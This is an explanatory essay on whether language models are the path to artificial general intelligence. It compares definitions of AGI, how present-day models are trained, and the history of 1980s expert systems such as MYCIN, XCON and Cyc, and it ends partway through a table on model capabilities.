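# Are language models the path to artificial general intelligence, or are other approaches needed?

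## What the question asks: AGI, language models and their rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the same range of intellectual tasks as a person, and about as well. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. The leading AI companies have put most of their money and computing power into language models, and some of the people who build them think more of the same work will produce AGI. Other researchers think the approach will stall, or that it still lacks something AGI requires.

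Much of the argument about AGI is between people who have the same facts. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and at the press briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took to mean marketing. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher who has used Astra, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that it did nothing he could not do on his own, only faster. That would not disqualify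 Astra under most definitions, which only require an AI to match people, but Goertzel thinks it lacks a creative spark.

Part of the dispute is about the technology, and part comes from people using the terms "AGI" and "language model" differently.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard, requiring AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a series of levels. "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new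 skills. Higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, then the 99th, then better than everyone.

Whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, counts as AGI depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that year that GPT-4 and its contemporaries already were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of topics and do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues answered that breadth without reliability is not enough, and rated the language models of the day "Emerging AGI", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a score of 27%. Morris and colleagues place the standard in OpenAI's charter near their 99th-percentile level, far above anything GPT-4 could do.

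A definition can also settle the question of the path in advance. The Hendrycks score adds up ten abilities, worth ten points each. GPT-5 earned 57 points in 2025, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A system that retains nothing can never score above 90, so anyone who adopts this definition has already accepted that AGI needs lasting learning. Under the charter, a system without lasting memory would qualify if it somehow outperformed people at most paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that their definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

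Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including creativity and long-term planning. In Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he adds that a model good enough to win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad should not get elementary maths wrong because of how a question is worded. Huang has set a much lower standard. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said months before Astra that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

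The Hendrycks and Morris definitions of AGI both leave out physical skill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, once listed cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among the tests an AGI should pass, yet he also signed the Hendrycks definition, which doesn't require it. People who think AGI must include physical skills will give far more weight to language models' failings in the physical world than people who would accept a system that can only do office work.

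All these definitions depend on what a system does, not how it does it. On that basis, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, that current language models are AGI. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They argued that leading models had met the first two and that few humans meet the last. Salvaggio (2026) replied in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that engineers build these systems to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so judging them by those signs is circular. This objection is a good reason to prefer unfamiliar problems to tests that resemble a system's training, but a weaker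 reason to deny that a system can do a task it has already done.

### How a present-day language model works

Developers build a language model in stages, and the name describes only the earliest of them.

In pretraining, software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network takes in the tokens so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The training loss is the average surprise at the token that really came next:

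$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Suppose the text reads "She unlocked the door with her key". If the network gives "key" a probability of 0.6 after "her", the loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.5. If it gives "key" only 0.05, the loss is about 3. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make "key" slightly more likely there. To write, the network draws a token from its predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

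Predicting text is harder than it sounds. To put a high probability on what follows "17 × 24 =" in a textbook, a network must either have memorised the product or be able to compute it. More generally, Agüera y Arcas told Musser, predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity.

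The next stage is reinforcement learning, an older idea that has nothing to do with text as such. A system finds itself in a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually a probability for each action, and learning means shifting the policy toward actions that bring more reward. In a simple version the weights change after each attempt according to

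$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the average reward so far. Say a robot picks between two doors at even odds, and only the left one opens, for a reward of 1. The average is 0.5. When the robot tries the left door, $R-b$ is +0.5 and that choice becomes likelier; when it tries the right door, $R-b$ is −0.5 and that choice becomes rarer. Nobody has to show the robot the correct door. It does have to try that door now and then by chance, though, and where success is so rare that a system never stumbles on it, there is no reward to learn from.

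Rewards often come late. A good move in chess may pay off forty moves on. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out a remedy in the 1980s, temporal difference learning, in which the system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the reward it can expect from each situation onward and corrects the estimate at every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward on that step, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, discounts later rewards. Over many games, the value of a win spreads back to the positions that led to it. Neuroscientists later found the same algorithm at work in the brain's dopamine system, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from Transformer, a publication on AI.

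When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, the action is the text it writes, and the reward can come from people's ratings or from an automatic check of the answer. This training can lead a model to reason at length in writing. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to write long chains of reasoning before its answers, and the programmer antirez stresses that it did so from a reward alone, with no worked examples to imitate. In another project, S1, as few as 1,000 examples were enough to start a model reasoning this way. Antirez takes both results as a hint that pretraining had already provided most of what reasoning requires. That seems right, since 1,000 examples are very few to learn mathematics from. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, still has the structure of an ordinary language model. It produces one token after another, and the extra tokens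 hold its intermediate steps.

Finally, a language model can use tools. It writes a request in an agreed format, such as a few lines of Python, and ordinary software recognises the request, runs the code and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Engineers call the software that manages this loop the harness, and it can greatly affect performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the goals and workings of unfamiliar environments, the AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from each request to the next.

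None of these stages lets a model keep learning in the ordinary sense, because its weights are fixed at release. A harness can add notes from yesterday's conversation to the model's input, but the conversation doesn't change the weights.

### Three versions of the claim

"Language models will lead to AGI" can mean at least three things.

The text-only claim is that next-token prediction is enough for AGI, given enough data and computing power. It is the easiest claim to attack, and hardly anyone at a leading laboratory still relies on it, since these laboratories all add reinforcement learning. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was rejecting something close to this claim when he said, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models).

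The current-recipe claim is that a language model is enough for AGI once developers add reinforcement learning and tools. Greg Brockman holds this claim, although his wording can suggest the other claim. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), he discussed the debate over how far text models can go and said OpenAI had "definitively answered that question — it is going to go to AGI". But he then described pretraining, followed by reinforcement learning in which the model practises solving problems, and then a harness that connects it to the world. He also counted speech and image generation as part of the same technology. When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on this approach, he answered "absolutely, yes".

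The missing-piece claim is that AGI will come from adding some new idea to today's models. Hassabis leans towards this view. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he guessed that AGI needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning (lasting learning after training ends), memory and long-term planning. He is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of AGI, and asks only whether they will be "the only component". He rejects LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

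Most of the disagreement today is between people who think the current recipe is enough and people who think a piece is missing. An objection to pure text prediction, such as that it only imitates what people have written, may therefore not apply to the systems in dispute, which also learn from reward. The two positions are not sharply separated. Hassabis remarks that scaling up itself involves innovation, so someone who believes in the current recipe can accept many new ideas without conceding anything. A fair test is whether a missing ability appears when developers do more of what they already do, or only after they change something basic, such as letting the weights keep changing after release.

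Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a language model approach. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus discusses Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic whose source code had leaked. Marcus found a file of 3,167 lines at its centre, much of it one big if-then structure with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM" and that its success vindicates systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. He also counts a code interpreter as symbolic AI. Brockman would call all of this the harness and count it as part of the language model approach. Marcus also attributes the agent's quality to the rules, but the post doesn't compare the same model with and without them, so it shows that the rules exist but not how much they contribute.

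### The rivals

Some of the alternatives would replace language models and others would add to them, and several come in both strengths.

Supporters of learning from experience want a system to get its knowledge by acting and observing the results, rather than from human-written text. The strong form of this proposal would start without any such text, while the mild form would let a language model keep learning after release.

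A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially as the result of an action, so that a system can simulate a plan before acting on it. LeCun left Meta and launched AMI Labs to build world models as a replacement for language models. His design compresses its input into an abstract summary and makes predictions at that level, without reproducing each pixel or word. The two approaches can also be combined. V-JEPA 2, a world model of this type from Meta, learned from more than a million hours of video, and its developers then got some of their best results by joining it to a language model, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

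Another group doubts that one general system is the right thing to build. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and proposes judging AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks. On this view, a language model is one specialised tool among several. Marcus takes a milder position, "different tools for different jobs", in which the skill is choosing the right combination.

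Soft optimisation is meant to make AI systems safer more than to make them more capable. When a system optimises hard for a proxy for a goal, the proxy tends to stop tracking the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A soft optimiser therefore limits how hard it searches for the best-scoring option. One design, the quantiliser, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Developers could apply such a limit to a language model or any of its rivals.

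Neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus favours, combine a neural network with explicit rules, search or proof checking, and most of them include a language model. Some earlier systems used rules alone. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. In the 1980s people had many of the same hopes for programs of this type, called expert systems, as they now have for language models.

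## Expert systems: the candidate of the 1980s

One of the best-known expert systems was MYCIN, which represented doctors' knowledge of bacterial infections as rules. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began building it in the early 1970s. They originally planned a simpler program that would check prescriptions and warn doctors about unsuitable antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, by MYCIN's developers, describes how they realised that such a program would first need expert knowledge of antibiotics, so they built a program that doctors could consult instead. A doctor answered questions at a terminal about a patient with a serious infection and received a list of likely causes and a recommended treatment.

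### How MYCIN reached a diagnosis

MYCIN had two main parts, a knowledge base that held the rules and an inference engine that applied them. This separation let the developers change a rule without reprogramming the rest. The engine contained no medical knowledge, and they later reused it for other subjects under the name EMYCIN.

In plain words, a rule might be that if a patient with meningitis had headaches and other neurological symptoms for at least a week before admission, then there is some evidence (0.6) that the cause is tuberculosis. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) mentions this as a clue to tuberculosis in a real case. The 0.6 is only for illustration.

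The engine mostly worked backwards, from a hypothesis to the evidence for it, a method called backward chaining. Suppose the hypothesis is that a fungus caused the infection. The engine looks for every rule whose "then" part mentions a fungal infection, and finds one that requires a weakened immune system. It then looks for rules that would establish whether the patient's immune system is weak. One of them infers this from certain drugs. No rule can work out which drugs the patient takes, so the program asks the doctor. The engine uses the answer to evaluate the rule about the immune system, and then the rule about fungal infection. An engine can also work from the known facts to whatever follows from them (forward chaining), but working backwards kept the questions on one line of thought at a time. It also made the program easy to explain. A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed to know about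 drugs, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply.

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number that was 1 for complete certainty and 0 for no evidence either way. (Negative numbers stood for evidence against.) Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who wrote MYCIN for a doctorate in computing, set out the scheme in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations* (1976). When two rules both supported the same conclusion, the program combined their certainty factors like this:

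$$CF = CF_1 + CF_2\,(1 - CF_1)$$

Suppose the rule about headaches gives tuberculosis a certainty of 0.6, and a second rule, about contact with an infected person, gives it 0.5. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 to full certainty, which is 1. The second closes half of that gap, adding 0.2 for a total of 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never pass 1. A rule counts for less if the doctor is unsure of the facts. If the first rule's premise had a certainty of only 0.5, its contribution would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the total would fall to 0.65.

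The formula is simple, but it treats every rule as separate evidence. If two rules respond to the same underlying fact, the program counts that fact twice and ends up too confident. The experts chose the numbers by judgement rather than calculating them from patient records.

### The blinded test of 1979

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had gone well, but the judges knew which advice came from the computer, and they disagreed among themselves about the right treatments. Yu and colleagues designed a better evaluation. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. The team wrote a detailed summary of what was known about each case before treatment. They gave the summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a junior doctor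 and a medical student. The human participants could take as long as they liked and look things up. The hospital's actual treatments made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each prescriber received 80 verdicts, eight for each of ten prescriptions.

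| Prescriber | Verdicts of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

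MYCIN came first by two verdicts out of 80, too few to show that it was better than the best specialist. Yu and colleagues reasonably concluded that it compared favourably with specialists at a leading hospital. It also prescribed drugs sparingly. The hospital's doctors had covered every treatable infection partly by prescribing several drugs at once; in six cases they gave two or three when one or none would have been enough. But in all three cases where MYCIN failed to win the approval of a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the judges wanted a broader combination until the laboratory had identified the organism.

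Yu and colleagues admitted that ten cases was a small sample. The test also left out much of a doctor's work, because someone else had examined the patients and summarized the findings in writing. The team said they had not yet studied whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, or who would be legally responsible. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

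The expert system that convinced businesses was built to handle orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker. Digital let each customer choose the parts of a computer system, and a typical system had about 90. Orders often lacked an essential component or contained parts that would not work together, so technical editors had to check each order and draw a plan for assembling it. Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this job and failed every time.

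In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began working on the problem. His program, which he called R1 and Digital renamed XCON, worked forwards from the order. A typical rule recognised a particular situation, such as a part that still needed a slot in a cabinet with enough free slots, and took the next step. If several rules fitted, the program applied the most specific one. Configuring one order took about 1,000 steps. McDermott had expected the program to try out arrangements and reject the bad ones, but he found that with enough rules it could pick the right step each time without backtracking.

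The first version had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he guessed it already had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules. Digital then had six experts check its work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and most in details that the human editors didn't bother with. Digital began using the program in January 1980 and expected it would soon get at least 90% of orders right.

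Between May and December 1980, the factories reported problems with about 40% of the orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five groups of roughly equal size. Two of these, bad input and people misunderstanding a correct result, were not the program's fault. The program was therefore at fault in about a quarter of the orders, not far from its rate of mistakes in the original test. McDermott concluded that after 50 test orders the program was still "a very inexperienced configurer", because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

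XCON improved, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. Time's *Technology* gives the same savings figure and adds that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use from which other companies could judge the technology's value. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System*, drawing on a 1989 account by Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital, gives the company's own estimate of around $40 million a year in savings, mostly from avoiding mistakes.

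The program also kept growing. It had about 850 rules at the end of 1980, 2,500 by the middle of the decade, 6,200 in 1987 and 10,129 in September 1988. One of the later rules, which the University of Auckland prints in full, uses 14 conditions and 5 actions just to place one type of disk drive in one type of cabinet. Every new product needed new rules and made old ones wrong. By 1987 about half the rules were changing every year. That meant some 3,100 changed rules a year, or about 12 every working day, and each had to fit with thousands of others. Digital eventually devised a new rule language, largely to make maintenance manageable.

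Stephen Polit, who worked on AI at Digital, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. His *R1 And Beyond* describes how Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. To avoid repeating this, the company set up a fourteen-week training course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

### Did anyone think expert systems would become AGI?

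The term AGI came into use only around the 2000s, so nobody in 1980 called expert systems a path to it. Most of the people who built them weren't aiming for general intelligence, and McDermott described XCON's task as very narrow. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had looked for general problem-solving methods that would work on any subject, and expert systems began as a retreat from that goal. DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the mid-1960s that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, did well because it contained a lot of knowledge about chemistry. MYCIN's developers, who based its design on DENDRAL, describe DENDRAL as the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods.

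The ambition for general intelligence came from the theory behind the programs. Allen Newell, who brought if-then rules of this kind into AI, valued them as a way to model human thinking. In 1976 he and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols and can create and change larger expressions made from them. Newell and Simon claimed that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, or action of the same scope as a person's. They meant that a large enough symbol system could have general intelligence if someone organised it properly, and that anything with general intelligence, including a human brain, would turn out to be a symbol system.

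If Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is right, MYCIN is the same kind of system as a mind and lacks only size and organisation. But Newell and Simon counted any general-purpose computer as a symbol system, so their claim that symbol systems are sufficient for general intelligence would also be true if a language model running on such a computer became AGI. The hypothesis therefore doesn't settle whether to write rules by hand. Belief in hand-written rules rested on a further idea, that intelligence mostly needs knowledge and that people can write this knowledge down.

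Doug Lenat and DENDRAL co-founder Edward Feigenbaum argued for that idea in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They began with the "Knowledge Principle", which is that a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well. Expert systems had already made that plausible. Lenat and Feigenbaum then proposed the more ambitious "Breadth Hypothesis", which is that a program also needs broad knowledge to handle unexpected situations. In such situations, a person can fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a quite different field, but a program that knows only about infections can do neither. The paper ties both ideas to thresholds, amounts of knowledge beyond which a program would become intelligent in a new way.

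Lenat had started building the broad knowledge base in 1984, in a project called Cyc. It was to contain facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that someone who died before you were born can't have known you. The plan was for people to enter knowledge by hand at first. From about the mid-1990s, the system would know enough to learn mostly by reading, and eventually it would do its own research. Lenat's slogan, as quoted in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, was "intelligence is ten million rules". But he didn't always describe the goal as a machine that would match people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he calls it "mental amplification", comparing it to the way cars and microphones extend what human bodies can do.

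Japan's government had a similar ambition. In 1982 it launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that would perform logical inferences in parallel at great speed. The planners wanted these machines to run software that could hold expert knowledge, reason with it, translate between languages and converse with ordinary users. A computer that did all this would have been much closer to a complete artificial mind than XCON was, though the planners did not promise such a mind. The project alarmed Japan's competitors. American computer companies pooled their research in a consortium called MCC, where Lenat began Cyc.

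It is fair to call expert systems a candidate for general intelligence if that means Cyc or the research programme as a whole. A company that bought software to check its orders was not investing in AGI, and its later disappointment with the software would be little evidence about whether a far larger set of rules could have been generally intelligent.

### Why the boom ended

The first difficulty was getting the knowledge out of the experts, which became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts can do far more than they can explain. McDermott found that the only reliable method was to show them XCON's mistakes, because they noticed what was missing only when they saw something go wrong. They once swore they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the job, but they hadn't. Special cases took about twice as many rules as the basic task. Sometimes nobody he had interviewed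 had the missing knowledge. For example, XCON completed faulty orders by adding the missing parts, which was one of the main reasons for building it. A factory manager then complained that this made the program less useful, because the factory's practice was to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest.

A second difficulty was brittleness. An expert system could do very well within its subject and fail absurdly just outside it. John McCarthy, who had proposed programs with common sense in the 1950s, gave an example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend only two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of cholera long before then. MYCIN had no representation of what happens to a patient over time. The program was still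 useful to doctors, who would see the problem at once, but it wasn't safe to use without one.

Adding more rules, the obvious remedy, doesn't work well for some problems. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026), who want to combine rules with neural networks, list three obstacles that AI based purely on logic ran into: hardly any subject has a complete set of rules, few statements about the world are true without exception, and a mind also has to use sights and sounds. Their example is a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. There are 2²⁵⁶ such images, about 10⁷⁷, so nobody could list the ones that show a cat, and people who recognise cats easily can't say what rule they follow.

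Then the market for specialized AI computers collapsed. Many AI programs of the time were written in Lisp, a programming language that ran slowly on ordinary machines, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed for it. From about 1987, general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money. *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter, reported in about 1990 that companies selling Lisp machines and expert system tools had been through three hard years, but that their customers had grown steadily more confident over the same period. The customers had built a few systems, seen them work, and begun to buy products that ran on the mainframes they already owned. One vendor, Intellicorp, later left expert systems for another kind of programming tool.

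The best evidence on what happened to the systems themselves comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), a telephone survey of companies whose commercial systems had appeared in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 about a third of the systems were still thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the rest or let them fall out of use. Forecasters had predicted sales of $4 billion, but the market turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Gill found that companies mostly stopped using systems because users hadn't accepted them, the developers had left, the company's priorities had changed, or nobody had managed the move from development to maintenance. Most of these systems had not failed technically or economically.

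Gill's findings count against the idea that expert systems simply didn't work, but they fit fairly well with the explanation that they were hard to maintain, because some of these managerial problems came from the technology. Losing a developer does much more harm when a system needs constant attention from someone with a year's special training. The one-third survival rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary business software lasted as long.

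### What became of Cyc and the Fifth Generation

The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s. Its engineers had built working parallel inference machines, but ordinary processors had improved so quickly that few people needed special ones. The machines also did not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, since fast inference was of limited use without knowledge to reason from.

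Cyc is a better test of the idea because it lasted much longer, with Lenat adding knowledge for almost forty years. By 1995 the project had taken a hundred person-years of work. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported about 100,000 general concepts and about a million hand-written axioms, or statements the system takes as true. That comes to 10,000 axioms per person per year, or about 40 every working day. At this rate, ten million rules would have needed a thousand person-years. The plan was to avoid this by having Cyc take over and learn by reading.

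Cyc never took over the work of adding to its own knowledge. Lenat ran Cycorp, the company that grew out of the project, until his death in 2023. By then the knowledge base had roughly 30 million assertions, three times the number in the slogan, and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. The average over the whole project was about 15,000 assertions per person-year, only 50% more than in the first decade, so there is no sign of the great acceleration that reading was supposed to bring. Cycorp found paying customers, including in government, and the system could carry out long chains of reasoning that people could check, but it did not become generally intelligent. A defender could answer that 30 million assertions is still too few, or that they were the wrong ones. But the thresholds in the 1987 paper were supposed to make the idea testable, and they can't do that if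 they are changed whenever a project passes them.

### Two readings of the history

The best-known explanation comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. His short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten hand-built human knowledge over 70 years of AI research. In his account, researchers build what they know about a subject into a program. This is satisfying and helps in the short run, but progress slows while computing gets cheaper. Then someone overtakes them with search or learning, the two methods Sutton thinks can keep improving as computing power grows. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.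 Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in the contents of minds, which are endlessly complex, and should instead build methods that can discover those contents.

Sutton's examples don't include expert systems, but Cyc fits his lesson almost perfectly. Its builders entered knowledge by hand, one statement at a time, and the cost of each statement hardly fell while the cost of computing fell enormously. The lesson explains the end of the commercial boom less well. No learning system replaced XCON in the late 1980s, when neural networks couldn't have done its job. Hand-written knowledge was the better method in 1980, as Digital's failed attempts with ordinary programs show. Sutton's argument is about the long run, and he grants that built-in knowledge helps at first. But someone who followed his advice in 1980 would have waited decades for it to work.

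On a different reading, people in the 1980s mistook the method that was working at the time for the whole of intelligence, and the error had little to do with rules. People have made the same mistake with other methods. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned from experience. Transformer recalls that the *New York Times* called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron thus attracted the same exaggerated hopes as expert systems, but by 1971 hand-written rules had temporarily displaced it. Someone who takes this view will expect language models to be one more useful part of intelligence.

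By Sutton's argument, pretraining looks like a method that should win because it is general and improves with more computing power, although Sutton himself has doubts about language models because they learn from human text. The second reading is a reason to be suspicious of any favoured method, but not a reason to think pretraining in particular will fail. The perceptron shows how weakly past disappointment predicts failure. Rosenblatt's design was far too small to do what the newspaper promised, but today's language models, which descend from it, can talk and write. If AGI is possible, some method will eventually achieve it, and until then its supporters will look just like the earlier enthusiasts who were wrong.

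### How far the comparison with language models goes

In both periods, test results made it easy to overestimate what a system could do. MYCIN matched specialists on written cases, but it covered only certain infections and did not account for the fact that patients can die while they wait. Language models have also done extremely well on written tests, and they too may lack something that any person with the same score would have. Their gaps are at least easier to look for, because anyone can give a language model a problem from another field and see what happens, whereas MYCIN could not attempt one.

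Both kinds of system also go out of date. Polit warned that an expert system without updates quickly becomes obsolete, and a language model's weights stay fixed after its release. People had to change thousands of XCON's rules by hand each year. The developers of a language model can train it on newer text or have the harness put new documents into its input, which takes far less work per fact. But neither kind of system learns on the job, as a new technical editor at Digital would have.

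The comparison with language models fails badly on the bottleneck that did most to stop expert systems from becoming general, which was getting knowledge out of experts through interviews. A language model instead learns facts, habits of phrasing and ways of solving problems from text that people wrote for other purposes, including much that the writers could never have stated as rules. It still misses knowledge that has left no trace in text or other data, but that is a much smaller gap than the one Lenat faced. Covering more subjects also takes less work. To move from infections to computer orders, engineers had to start again with an empty knowledge base, and Cyc's builders spent person-years on every new subject. One pretrained network covers both subjects, and what it learns from one can help with the other. Anyone who argues that language models will fail because Cyc failed has to explain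 why this difference doesn't matter.

One advantage of expert systems over language models was that their mistakes were easier to correct. When XCON put a disk drive in the wrong cabinet, an engineer could find the rule responsible, read it and correct it. A language model's knowledge is spread across billions of weights, so there is usually no single place to fix a mistake. Its developers can train it further on examples of the right answer, but they then have to test whether the mistake is gone and whether anything else has changed.

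## The case that language models are the path

Supporters of language models believe that learning to predict text has removed the bottleneck that held back Cyc, and that developers can reach AGI mostly by improving their current methods. They reason that a network can't predict text well without learning much about what the text describes. Its errors fall predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and reinforcement learning then turns its knowledge into skill at tasks. Nobody has yet found a point where the gains stop.

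### From prediction to skill

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a version of this case in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks of pretraining as compression. A program that can predict text can also compress it by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, and the more regularities it captures, the smaller the compressed file. For example, a file that lists the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million lines, but a program that can add needs only a short description to recreate it.

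This shows that knowing a subject helps with prediction, but not that training will produce the knowledge. A network can also reduce its errors by learning shallow patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Pachocki's best evidence comes from OpenAI, which measures each model's average loss on material kept out of training, currently its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. When OpenAI moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics, which shallow word patterns could hardly explain.

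Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes, so a model must already have some chance of producing the right solution, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The sample efficiency black hole*. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one success in 1,000 attempts for training to reinforce. If its chance on each attempt is one in a million, the chance of at least one success falls to 0.1%. Better pretraining raises the chance of success on each attempt, so the model can learn from harder problems.

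Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The table shows some of his figures for OpenAI's models, taken from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number.

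| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
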